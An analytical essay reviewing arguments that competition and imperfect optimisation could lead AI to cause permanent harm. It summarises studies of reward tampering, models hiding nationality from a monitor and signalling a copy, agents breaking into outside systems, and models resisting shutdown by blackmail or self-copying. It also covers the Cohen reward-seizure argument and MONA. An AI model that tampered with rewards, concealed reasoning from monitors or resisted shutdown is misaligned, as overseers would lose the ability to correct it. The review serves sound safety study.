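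How worried we should be depends on how much keeping what we value slows our growth. If everyone's resources grow by 5% a year, and one group spends 1% of each year's growth on things it enjoys, it will fall only about 5% behind in a century. It could also compete as hard as everyone else and spend more on those things later. In the example of the firms that skimp, the careful ones did so badly because caution reduced their annual growth by two percentage points. Selection is most dangerous when keeping something valuable greatly slows growth and the competition has no end.

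### An economy that nobody steers

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story about how this could happen to an economy. Software learns to manage companies, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade construction, materials and electricity mainly with each other, until they need nothing from people. They sell their goods so cheaply that nobody can show in court that consumers are worse off. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, water and oxygen.

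Critch then changes the details. In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more business and the strict ones relent. The ending is the same each time. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. Making one company or one AI system safe might therefore change very little, because another would take its place. He recommends working both on the systems' preferences and on reducing the competitive pressure between them.

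Paul Christiano objected that the story leaves out the most important part, which is why each company's software lets its owners die when they run out of food and oxygen. Software that served its owners would get them some, so competition alone doesn't explain the deaths unless the software has stopped doing what its owners want. Critch answers that the owners give up control themselves. Reviewing every decision slows a company down, so each board tells its software to check in less often, even though all the boards would prefer that none of them did.

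That answer describes a prisoner's dilemma, and it plausibly explains the loss of supervision. It explains extinction less convincingly, because the owners would have to keep accepting each bargain even when their lives were at stake, and the software would have to be bad at negotiating for them. The story shows how rivalry could weaken people's ability to correct mistakes, but it gives no evidence of how likely this is.

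### Competing for approval

Competition can also keep a proxy close to the goal it stands for, as John and colleagues argue, if customers can tell when a firm is serving them badly. A shop that lies about its mattresses will lose business once people have slept on them, but customers who are misled about a retirement plan might not find out within the seller's lifetime.

*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) presents a computer model in which both mechanisms operate. In each round, agents decide how hard to work after seeing how their rivals are doing. Some of the lowest scorers then drop out, and new agents who have learned the winners' practices replace them. A number *i*, between −1 and 1, represents how much information the proxy carries about the goal. Agents who work only for the proxy still advance the goal somewhat when *i* is above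 0, but harm it when *i* is below 0.

The corruption in this model settles at a level that depends on *i* and on how much the agents want to do their jobs well for their own sake, rather than continuing to grow as the title suggests. Fiercer competition mainly changes how strongly and quickly the agents move towards the proxy, and they work hardest when competition is moderate. So in this model, competition produces a worse outcome than no effort at all only when the proxy is bad enough to make *i* negative. Braganza offers reasons to think that real systems behave like this, but the model itself is not evidence that they do.

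In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested something similar with real language models. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news stories, with instructions to be truthful. Each model wrote two versions for every product, politician or story. Another language model then played an audience of 20 people, who each said what they thought and chose one version. El and Zou trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

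They then compared each trained model with its untrained version on new material. A different language model checked the output of both for falsehoods and other harmful content. These are some of the results for the second method.

| Job and model | Change in share of contests won, in percentage points | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
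| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In five of the six rows, the model won more often and misled people more often. One sales pitch praised the soft silicone of a watch case, although the product description never mentioned silicone. One post changed the number of people killed in a bombing from 78 to 80. The 189% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, which El and Zou emphasise, started from a very low level, and about 95% of the posts still contained none. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so success with an audience doesn't have to come from lying.

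The simulated audience is the obvious weakness. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. But those people only read the pitches and never bought the products, so they couldn't discover whether the claims were true. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish made-up claims. The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by short biographies, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign statements still increased. On average, election disinformation did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

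The experiment also included little competition. The models never responded to a rival, and none was driven out of the market. A monopoly that trained a model to sell as much as possible could get the same result. The study gives stronger evidence that pursuing an audience's approval can damage honesty than that competition forces anyone to pursue it. OpenAI did show some restraint. Its public training service rejected the election material when El and Zou tried to train a model on it, but had no comparable restriction on training models for sales or social media.

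### AI companies in 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The example of the two firms would lead us to expect this. A company far ahead can pause for a while and lose little, but one in a close race would lose customers to its rivals, and the new policy removes the promise in that second case.

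Events later that year fit less well. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training for two weeks and, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after more incidents, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given in internal tests.

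OpenAI held back a finished product while Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, so rivalry does not leave companies without a choice. But the pauses don't necessarily mean that OpenAI put safety ahead of its own interests. In the example, a firm that cuts safety spending gains 8 in savings and sales and loses 3 through accidents. If a public scandal convinced it that it would lose 9 from another accident, it would do better to keep up its safety spending even if its rival made cuts.

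All the pauses followed incidents or faults that the company's own tests had found. They are good evidence that companies will stop when a danger is visible and likely to hurt them soon. They do not show whether companies would give up a lead to prevent harm that is decades away or that falls mostly on other people. By early October, it was also too soon to know whether the companies that held back would lose ground because of it.

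In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI, while Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. Someone who took the prisoner's dilemma seriously would make a similar offer, agreeing to make a small sacrifice alone but larger ones only if the others joined in.

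Evaluators inside the companies would supply the monitoring that Ostrom found in successful commons. They could also help rivals find out sooner when a company cuts corners, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. But the villages she studied could keep outsiders away, whereas a new or foreign AI company can ignore any agreement it hasn't joined. The villages could also punish rule-breakers. On 29 September, six American technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks it would not face the kind of fine that would change the two firms' decision.

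## From accumulated harm to a permanently worse future

If a voluntary accord fails, people can write a better one. The fifth step of the argument requires harm that people don't correct in time and cannot fully undo. China's famine was vast, but the government eventually gave up the policies that had caused it, and later generations ate far better. The strongest conclusion holds only if a failure is at least as large as that famine and nobody can end it.

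### What would make harm permanent

Extinction is the clearest case of a permanently worse future, because nobody is left to recover. *Lock-in* is a state of affairs that later people can no longer change, or can change only with extreme difficulty or sacrifice. People might also lose the ability to notice that something is wrong, or the power to do anything about it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts survivors as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. They might still keep their formal authority, as when a parliament goes on voting after its votes have stopped having any effect.

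Harm can last a long time without being permanent. If people have a 1% chance each year of correcting a harm, it will last about a century on average, and the chance that it lasts a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. If that yearly chance instead halves every century, because people gradually lose the skills or power they would need, there is about a 13% chance that they never correct it. For harm to be permanent, the chance of correcting it has to keep falling or drop to zero.

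### When measured goals take over

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes how this could happen slowly. Suppose you want Bob to vote for Alice. You can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. But if you want to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, trial and error is much less useful, because you won't find out soon whether you helped. Machine learning lets people try far more strategies, so it helps most with goals that they can measure quickly.

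Christiano imagines companies, police forces and legislatures adopting such systems. The police drive down complaints, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. Investors own increasingly profitable companies, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is changing the world. For a while people notice these problems and improve the measures. As the systems become more complicated, people need automated help to do this, and they have to judge that help by what they can measure. Eventually they can no longer steer society, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

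The story assumes that people fail to make AI systems do what their designers intend. In the comments on his essay, Christiano said he thought people would more likely than not succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

An early critic of the essay objected that earlier optimisation methods had turned out to be harmless. The critic argued that people try a new method on everything, soon see where it fails, and stop using it there. In the late 1940s, for example, the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient way to find the best combination of quantities within given limits, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next answer included 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

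But Dantzig could read the menu before he ate anything. When a system acts on its own, people may notice a mistake only after the damage is done, as Hugging Face did. The critic also saw no sign of the problem in 2019, when AI did very little of the world's work. The flattering version of GPT-4o has since shown that easily measured goals can crowd out better ones, though OpenAI withdrew it within days.

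The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a harder problem. To suppress complaints for years despite journalists and independent surveys, police software would need to understand people about as well as we do. Such software could probably also follow a vague instruction such as "make the city safer", so it isn't obvious why it would minimise complaints instead. Christiano replied that the software may understand the instruction perfectly, but its developers choose between systems by their results and cannot distinguish one that aims for a safe city from one that aims for a good rating.

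Ngo answered that people can check a system much more carefully after they start using it than while training it. Training a system on quick ratings would not reward it for cheating on a long survey it had never encountered. This is a good argument about the first such system, but if a city replaces every system that does badly on the survey, it is selecting for systems that do well on it, and the survey becomes another target.

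This scenario also depends on institutions handing over a great deal of power. Ngo thinks most police forces and government departments are under so little pressure to improve any number that over-optimisation hardly threatens them. Large technology companies have plenty of cash, and governments already regulate banks and hospitals to prevent much smaller harms. He also expects systems with different targets to interfere with each other, partly cancelling out their effects. His argument is convincing for institutions as they are now, though English hospitals changed quickly once managers could lose their jobs over waiting times. It is less convincing for companies in a close race.

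### How a bad state could become locked in

Ngo expects people to make an unprecedented effort to stop an unprecedented harm. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, gives five reasons why they might fail:

- Any company or government that stops using the systems falls behind those that continue.
- The people who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions.
- It remains unclear whether anything is wrong, because the systems improve the figures everyone looks at, such as income and reported satisfaction. Critics have only a vague sense that life could be better.
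- Society comes to depend on the systems as it depends on electricity, and closes the schools that once trained people to do the work.
- The systems resist, because switching them off would lower their scores.

Clarke finds historical examples of several of these. British settlers in New Zealand sold guns and metal tools to the Māori, and each tribe had to trade or risk defeat by neighbours who did. By 1848 the settlers had bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Trade made the Māori richer at first, but once the British were established they broke agreements and turned to confiscation and war. Farming, another example, arguably made people less healthy for thousands of years, yet farmers outnumbered and displaced hunter-gatherers, and a large farming population could not go back to hunting.

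These examples show that a group can lose control gradually, through choices that each made sense at the time. They are weaker evidence that the loss would be permanent. Farming eventually supported societies that were much healthier than any hunter-gatherers. The New Zealand example is closer, but the British were people who had their own aims from the start. It is uncertain whether software trained on a measured target would behave like them. Clarke calls the historical evidence far from decisive and suggests looking for cases where similar forces did not lead to lock-in.

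The ozone layer is one such case. In the 1980s, the companies that made the chemicals destroying it stood to lose money and disputed the science, and no country could solve the problem alone. Governments still agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals, and have since phased out nearly all of them. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. It helped that companies could make substitutes, so people could keep using refrigerators.

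The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Clarke's post, said that dependence and resistance were his main reasons to expect lock-in. That seems right. Competition, lobbying and confusion can delay a correction for decades, and dependence makes it harder. But if the systems get better each year at resisting correction, the chance of correcting them could keep falling.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that Christiano's slow decline could last. He argued that if people still have systems that mostly do what they want, they will use them to build better ones and undo much of the damage, but if they have lost the power to do that, they will lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano agreed that the slow decline might be short, perhaps only a year or two before much more drastic changes.

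It is also unclear how bad the locked-in world would be. Clarke's possibilities range from people slowly dying out to people leading worthwhile lives, better than ours, but with little influence over what happens beyond Earth. Christiano seems to have had something like the better end in mind. If so, whether that outcome counts as a catastrophe depends on how much one cares about what people could have achieved with the rest of the universe. Someone who cares mainly about how people's lives go might welcome it.

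### Societies that no longer need people

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a broader version of the slow route, which they called *gradual disempowerment*. It could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI system trying to seize power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If machines do all this more cheaply, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want. Losing influence in one area can also lead people to lose it in another, as when companies that employ nobody lobby a government that no longer depends on income tax.

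*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how this might begin. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with machines that work alone. These teams might win because they are faster, even if their work reflects their human members' values less well.

Countries that live on oil revenue offer a comparison, because their governments need less from taxpayers. In 2001, Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that oil had made them less democratic. So a government that needs its citizens less doesn't necessarily stop serving them. The comparison is only partial, though, because even the richest oil states still need people to work and fight.

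In a discussion of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician could win an election by opposing a government that let people starve. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser, people would be better at spotting bad bargains. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replies that he thinks even perfectly loyal advisers might not solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. Two countries in an arms race, for instance, might both have brilliant AI diplomats and still fail to reach a settlement. He isn't certain, and says it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

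Ngo points out that people with little bargaining power have sometimes been treated better because the powerful changed their minds about what was right. Ending the slave trade, for example, was very expensive for Britain. This gives some hope as long as people are in charge, but a system that pursues a measured target may have no conscience to appeal to.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises these stories for describing a society that slides into catastrophe, each loss of influence leading to further losses, with hardly any opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and fight over it, perhaps before the most powerful systems exist. Such resistance makes a smooth decline less likely. However, he also includes lock-in among the things that could shape the outcome, and a society can fight hard over a technology and still end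 up dependent on it.

Gradual disempowerment could therefore deprive people of much of their influence even if nobody intended it. It is much harder to judge whether they could regain it, because they have some chance as long as they can still vote, own things and switch machines off. Gradual disempowerment is most likely to end in permanent harm if something actively stops people from regaining their influence.

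### An agent that protects its reward

An agent might do this to protect its reward. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne make this argument in a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI agent as its reward. The agent doesn't know how the reward works, so it has to form hypotheses. One is that the reward is the number the box displays, and another is that it is the number the camera reads.

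Everything the agent has observed fits both hypotheses equally well. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent learns that it needs to control only what the camera sees, not the state of the world. Cohen and colleagues argue that the same problem would arise with any signal people used to tell an agent about its goal, because the agent could always suspect that the signal itself was the goal.

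The agent then has a reason to stop anyone from taking the paper away. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 a day, discounts by a factor of 0.999 per day, and has a 0.1% chance each day of losing control of the camera for good. Its expected total is

1/(1 − 0.999 × 0.999) ≈ 500.

Without the danger, the total would be 1,000. The agent would therefore give up almost half of every day's reward to remove the danger. If the danger were only one in a million per day, the total would be about 999, and removing the danger would add 0.1%.

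Even a gain that small could endanger people. Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent could always use more energy to make its reward slightly more secure, and that people need some of that energy to grow food. But this assumes that the agent has no better use for the energy and can take it safely. If taking more provoked people to fight back and they had any real chance of winning, the agent might do better to leave them alone.

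Cohen and colleagues state their assumptions, several of which are debatable. They assume that the agent is at least as good as people at working out how its environment behaves, and that it plans rationally when it is uncertain. Turner's objection to treating reward as an agent's aim applies here, though the o3 experiments and the Hugging Face breach weaken it.

They also assume that the agent has no strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. A language model might have one, because it was trained on a lot of text about what people want and could easily infer that nobody built the box to reward pieces of paper. But its training text also describes AI systems that cheat. Another assumption is that the agent would lose little by testing the two hypotheses, which is plausible for the piece of paper but less so if people are watching and would switch the agent off.

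The last assumptions are that a plan to take control exists and that a sufficiently advanced agent could beat people who tried to stop it. Cohen and colleagues argue that if an agent can act in enough different ways, we should expect it to be able to do most things that we can't rule out in theory. This is the weakest part of the argument when applied to any particular system, because it depends on what the system can reach and how much more capable it is than the people and other systems opposing it. If every assumption holds, though, the harm is probably permanent. The agent would work to keep the chance of correction close to zero, and people might not survive the competition for resources.

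### From imperfect training to loss of control

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent wants reward. They begin with the ordinary errors of machine learning. The gap between a trained system's score and the best possible score is

total error = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error.

Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best solution. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations the system will meet. For example, a program that learned to recognise insects from photographs taken among leaves may fail on an insect in front of a plain wall. Approximation error arises because no real system can represent every possible solution. None of the three can be negative, and in practice none is zero.

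Nobody can write down everything that people want, so even a perfectly trained system would have the wrong objective. Maier and colleagues conclude that some mismatch between what developers intend and what a system does is unavoidable. That is hard to dispute, but a mismatch can be as small as one mislabelled photograph.

The next step in the argument is much weaker. Maier and colleagues call strong Goodhart, in which further optimisation makes the goal worse, a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. They reason that the mismatch can grow in any of the many directions the objective doesn't cover, so its tail is probably heavier than the goal's. But a heavy tail makes optimising worse than not optimising only if the largest errors also favour bad options. They are right that developers can't know in advance where the harm would begin, but that isn't evidence that it begins soon, or at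 all.

The first link is also in tension with the later ones, because if training always stops short of the best score, the system may never reach the extremes at which the goal collapses. A system can do serious damage well before then, so this doesn't refute the argument, but it means the mathematical results don't settle the matter.

The final link is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. If this is true of trained systems, one with a mistaken goal will tend to resist correction, and once capable enough, it will succeed. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to copy themselves or used blackmail to avoid shutdown. The researchers had designed those situations to create a conflict, so the experiments are evidence that models can behave this way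 but little evidence of how often they would.

### Whether most goals lead to power

Researchers have tried to make instrumental convergence precise in several theorems. The best known, by Alex Turner and colleagues, shows that in certain environments, optimal behaviour keeps more options open for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can turn left, where it will be switched off, or right, where it can choose between three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, there is a 3/4 probability that going right is its best choice. With 99 outcomes on the right, the probability is 99%.

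The result in this example depends mostly on counting every possible ranking equally. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they could train an agent to value being switched off when someone asks. The theorem also describes agents that behave optimally, which trained agents may not do. Finally, going right only keeps the agent running, which is much less than taking power from everybody else.

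The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. It is easy to accept that money and computing power are useful for many goals, but much harder to show that most goals would lead an agent to take so much of them that humanity lost control. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* needs something like this stronger claim, because its fourth premise is that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of goals.

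Thorstad's criticism leaves open whether a particular system will seek power. A developer who trains an agent to run a company for years will probably reward it for gaining resources and staying in business, whether or not most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler raised a different objection in 2025, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They disputed the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals from change. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips, but at noon it drops that goal and starts wanting to make staples. Before noon, it pursues paperclips as well as it can. After noon, it no longer has that goal, so it has no reason to pursue the means to it. It never neglects the means to a goal it has, so giving up the goal isn't irrational in that sense.

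This is a good reason to doubt that rationality alone requires agents to protect their goals, but it is less reassuring about what a trained agent would do. At 11:59, a program that compares plans by how many paperclips each would produce will reject a plan to change its goal, because that plan would produce fewer. The objection also doesn't stop resources, or staying switched on, from being useful.

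In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks whether people would necessarily lose power if AI systems gained it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three ways Bales discusses in which this could happen: AI systems could exercise power over people directly, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or become the main influence on humanity's future. Cohen's agent would do all three. Christiano's slow route could lead to the third while people remained comfortable, so they would permanently lose influence but perhaps not much else.

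### How exactly an AI system must share our values

Many arguments for catastrophe assume that a powerful system with slightly wrong values would produce a terrible world. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this assumption in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He imagined minds with almost all of our values but no sense of boredom. They might find the best experience and repeat it forever, and we would regard their future as nearly worthless.

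In 2022 the researcher Katja Grace replied that small errors in values may not be catastrophic. People already differ in what they value, and few of us think the future would be worthless if it followed our neighbour's values. She also doubted that machines would fail to learn something as important as boredom. A program that learns from photographs to generate human faces produces faces that look right, including the nose, even though nobody specified that faces have noses.

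The example is a good one, but a system that pursues a goal looks for whatever scores highest, while the program in the example generates typical faces. If you search for the image that scores highest on a program's measure of how much something looks like a face, you can get a strange pattern that nobody would recognise as one. Similarly, a system may have an excellent idea of an ordinary good life and still be badly wrong about the best conceivable one, because it has had no examples to learn from.

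Neth's example with welfare now and welfare later suggests that both sides are partly right. Halving the weight of later welfare reduced total welfare by less than 3%, but a weight close to zero left nothing for later. The loss from halving is small only if each good becomes harder to increase as there is more of it. If a machine could turn one good into another at a constant rate, even a small error in the weights would lead it to produce only one of them.

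Small errors could still matter a great deal if they were locked in. A future that permanently lost 3% of its value would still be very good, but over millions of years the lost 3% might add up to more than everything humanity has achieved so far. Few people would call such a loss a catastrophe, though, and Grace is right if a mistaken system would do no more harm than that.

### Goodhart's law taken to extinction

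*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) states the most extreme version of the idea as a hypothesis, *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, which holds that pursuing virtually any specified goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. The paper leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and examines what a formal model would need to contain before it could help us find out.

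The argument that Kovarik and colleagues examine starts from the premise that any specification of our values will be imperfect. A machine with an imperfect goal has reason to change its surroundings, because it can take almost anything apart for resources. People need their surroundings to survive, so enough change would kill them. The last premise is that restrictions won't hold against a sufficiently powerful machine. For example, a robot that must stay inside a chalk circle could persuade someone outside to act for it, build a second robot without that restriction, or rub out the chalk.

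A model that leaves out any of these possibilities can't test the premise that relies on it. In CoastRunners, for instance, a boat can crash, but no outcome represents human extinction. A model in which the machine has two buttons marked "help" and "harm" leaves out the difficulty of specifying our values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has the same limitation, because things like community wellbeing enter it as ready-made quantities. It also includes nobody whom the machine could trick into helping it escape its limits.

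Adding all this makes a model more realistic but also much harder to solve. To prove anything, experts have to find the machine's best strategy and show that it is the best. They can do this for some simple games, but not for a world full of people, tools and laws of physics that the designer doesn't fully understand. The obvious alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful systems, but that could cause the disaster if the hypothesis is true. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that the risk might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

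That conclusion is a little too pessimistic, as they partly recognise when they propose studying the smaller questions separately. Researchers can already test whether trained agents tamper with their graders, look for ways round restrictions or resist being switched off. They can't test the hypothesis about extreme optimisation itself. Even if that hypothesis is true, it doesn't imply that extinction is likely, because a goal that is deadly at the extreme could be harmless at every level of optimisation that machines reach.

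## Whether shorter horizons or weaker optimisation reduce the risk

If a goal becomes deadly only when a machine pursues it to the extreme, developers could reduce the risk by limiting how far ahead the machine plans or how hard it searches for a high score. Several researchers think that long horizons are the danger for AI systems, even though impatience gave Clark's whaling company a reason to wipe out its whales.

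Both views can be right because they concern different harms. An impatient whaler ignores what happens after he has sold his catch, but for the same reason he won't spend twenty years trying to control the fisheries ministry. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step for honest work. It could instead earn nothing for 200 steps while it takes control of its reward, and then earn 10 per step forever. With a discount factor of γ, taking control earns more only if 10γ²⁰⁰ is greater than 1, so γ must be above about 0.989. A machine that counts only the next 100 steps would never do it, though its actions in those steps might still hurt people later.

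### The case against long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, extend Michael Cohen's argument about agents that protect their reward to a wider class, long-term planning agents, which they define as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time. If people might one day withhold an advanced agent's reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove them from the process when it can. An agent with any other long-term goal has a similar incentive if people might interfere with that goal.

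Testing may not reveal the problem. To find out whether an agent would escape, testers would have to give it a real chance to, and it might succeed. They could offer a fake chance, but this works only until an agent sees through it, and such an agent has good reason to behave well until the test is over. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen warned that researchers could spend years showing that the method works on the best available agents and learn nothing about the first agent that recognises the test. By the end of the training that OpenAI studied, a fifth of the o3 model's attempts already included a statement that it was probably in a test.

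Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and to control the resources needed to build them. Cohen accepts that some such agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but he objects that nobody knows how to tell which ones. He would relax the rules once somebody does.

The argument is strongest for agents much more capable than their testers. It is weaker for current ones, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face left transcripts full of evidence. A ban would also need a legal measure of capability. Cohen says this would have to be a proxy, so developers would have reason to stay just below the limit without making their agents safer. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own, which should be easier to observe than capability. However, a developer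 might split one long sequence into several short ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recommends building systems that explain the world and answer questions instead of acting in it. People could also use these systems to guard against agents that others build anyway.

Cohen has designed his own alternative, in which an agent talks to one person in a sealed room and counts only the reward it receives during the current episode. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens. The agent may understand how its advice will affect the outside world, but nothing that happens there can change its reward.

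Cohen admits that an agent like this would be inconvenient for some purposes, because it couldn't interact quickly with the economy. His interviewer expected that businesses, if left alone, would build agents without the restriction. A company whose agent has to wait for someone to open a door will lose to one whose agent trades directly. A law requiring the restriction could remove that disadvantage among the companies it covers, but they would still compete with companies in countries without such a law.

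### Short-term goals and tampering

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that people can get most of the benefits of AI from systems with short-term goals. The distant future is hard to predict however clever you are, so extra intelligence gives less of an advantage the further ahead you plan. A company's leaders may care about its profits in ten years, but they ask their engineers for things like a faster website, which they can measure within days. AI systems could do the engineering while people kept control of the strategy. With help from many such systems, people might also compete successfully with an AI system that had long-term goals.

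Paul Christiano replied that short-term training can create long-term goals. Suppose a company trains a system to write software. Running the code is far more informative than reading it, so the company scores the system on how the software performs and what users say in the first hour. This favours good software, but also software that falsifies its logs or suppresses complaints for that hour.

Weeks later the company discovers the tampering, marks those cases as bad and trains the system on them. The system may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that people would discover within a few weeks. In the second case, the company has accidentally lengthened the system's horizon. A company can also end up with longer-horizon systems without retraining. If 5% of systems have long-term goals and the other 95% keep getting caught taking short-term opportunities, a company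 that discards the offenders will be left with the 5%. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

A commenter objected that tampering isn't like pollution, because much of the harm falls on the company that uses the system. Companies already take expensive precautions against dishonest employees and false accounts. Christiano agreed that tampering would probably do them some harm. But he thought that if a problem was common enough to affect profits, a company could usually train it away quickly, though this training might teach the system to hide the problem. Companies that refused to train this way would be at a disadvantage.

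His account fits METR's warning that a fall in detected cheating may only mean a model has become better at hiding it. Short training episodes also may not produce agents with short horizons. Some of the Hugging Face agents looked beyond their own episodes when they ended their runs to help the others.

### Replacing foresight with approval

Perhaps developers can keep the horizon short and still get far-sighted behaviour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method for this, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm credits each action with the reward it earns immediately plus the discounted total of everything that follows. Under MONA, the credit for an action is

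immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where the approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. This is how the chess student learned from a grandmaster who judged each move. The overseer has to decide without seeing how the action turns out.

Suppose an agent can take an early step that lets it cheat later. In ordinary training, the reward for cheating also reinforces that early step. With MONA it doesn't, so the agent has no incentive to take the step, even if the overseer would never have noticed the trick.

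In one experiment, a small Gemini model had to assess invented loan applications without regard to nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave nationality out, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while whether the applicant had money left over predicted it only 70% of the time. A model that scored well above 70% had probably found a way to use nationality.

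The model with ordinary training did better, and the monitor hardly ever penalised it. It had learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of its summaries. When a Welsh teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary described her debt as very low compared with her income. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that she had very little money to spare. The model's decisions became much less accurate when the researchers changed only the nationalities. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change made no difference to its decisions. It had received no credit for rewriting an application in a way that helped the later decision.

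The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model scored higher for mentioning nationality. The model with ordinary training still hid it. The monitor therefore probably didn't cause the concealment, and the researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

Another experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent on a small grid earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. The task ended when a camera detected a box going in. If the agent blocked the camera with one box, it could push both boxes in and earn nearly twice as much. Agents with short horizons pushed in one box, while those with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but there was still a range of horizons in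 which it did the task without blocking the camera.

The approval in MONA must not depend on real outcomes, so the method is only as good as the overseer's predictions. In one version of the loan experiment, the approval came from having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking whether it was correct. The model learned to send hidden signals to the copy.

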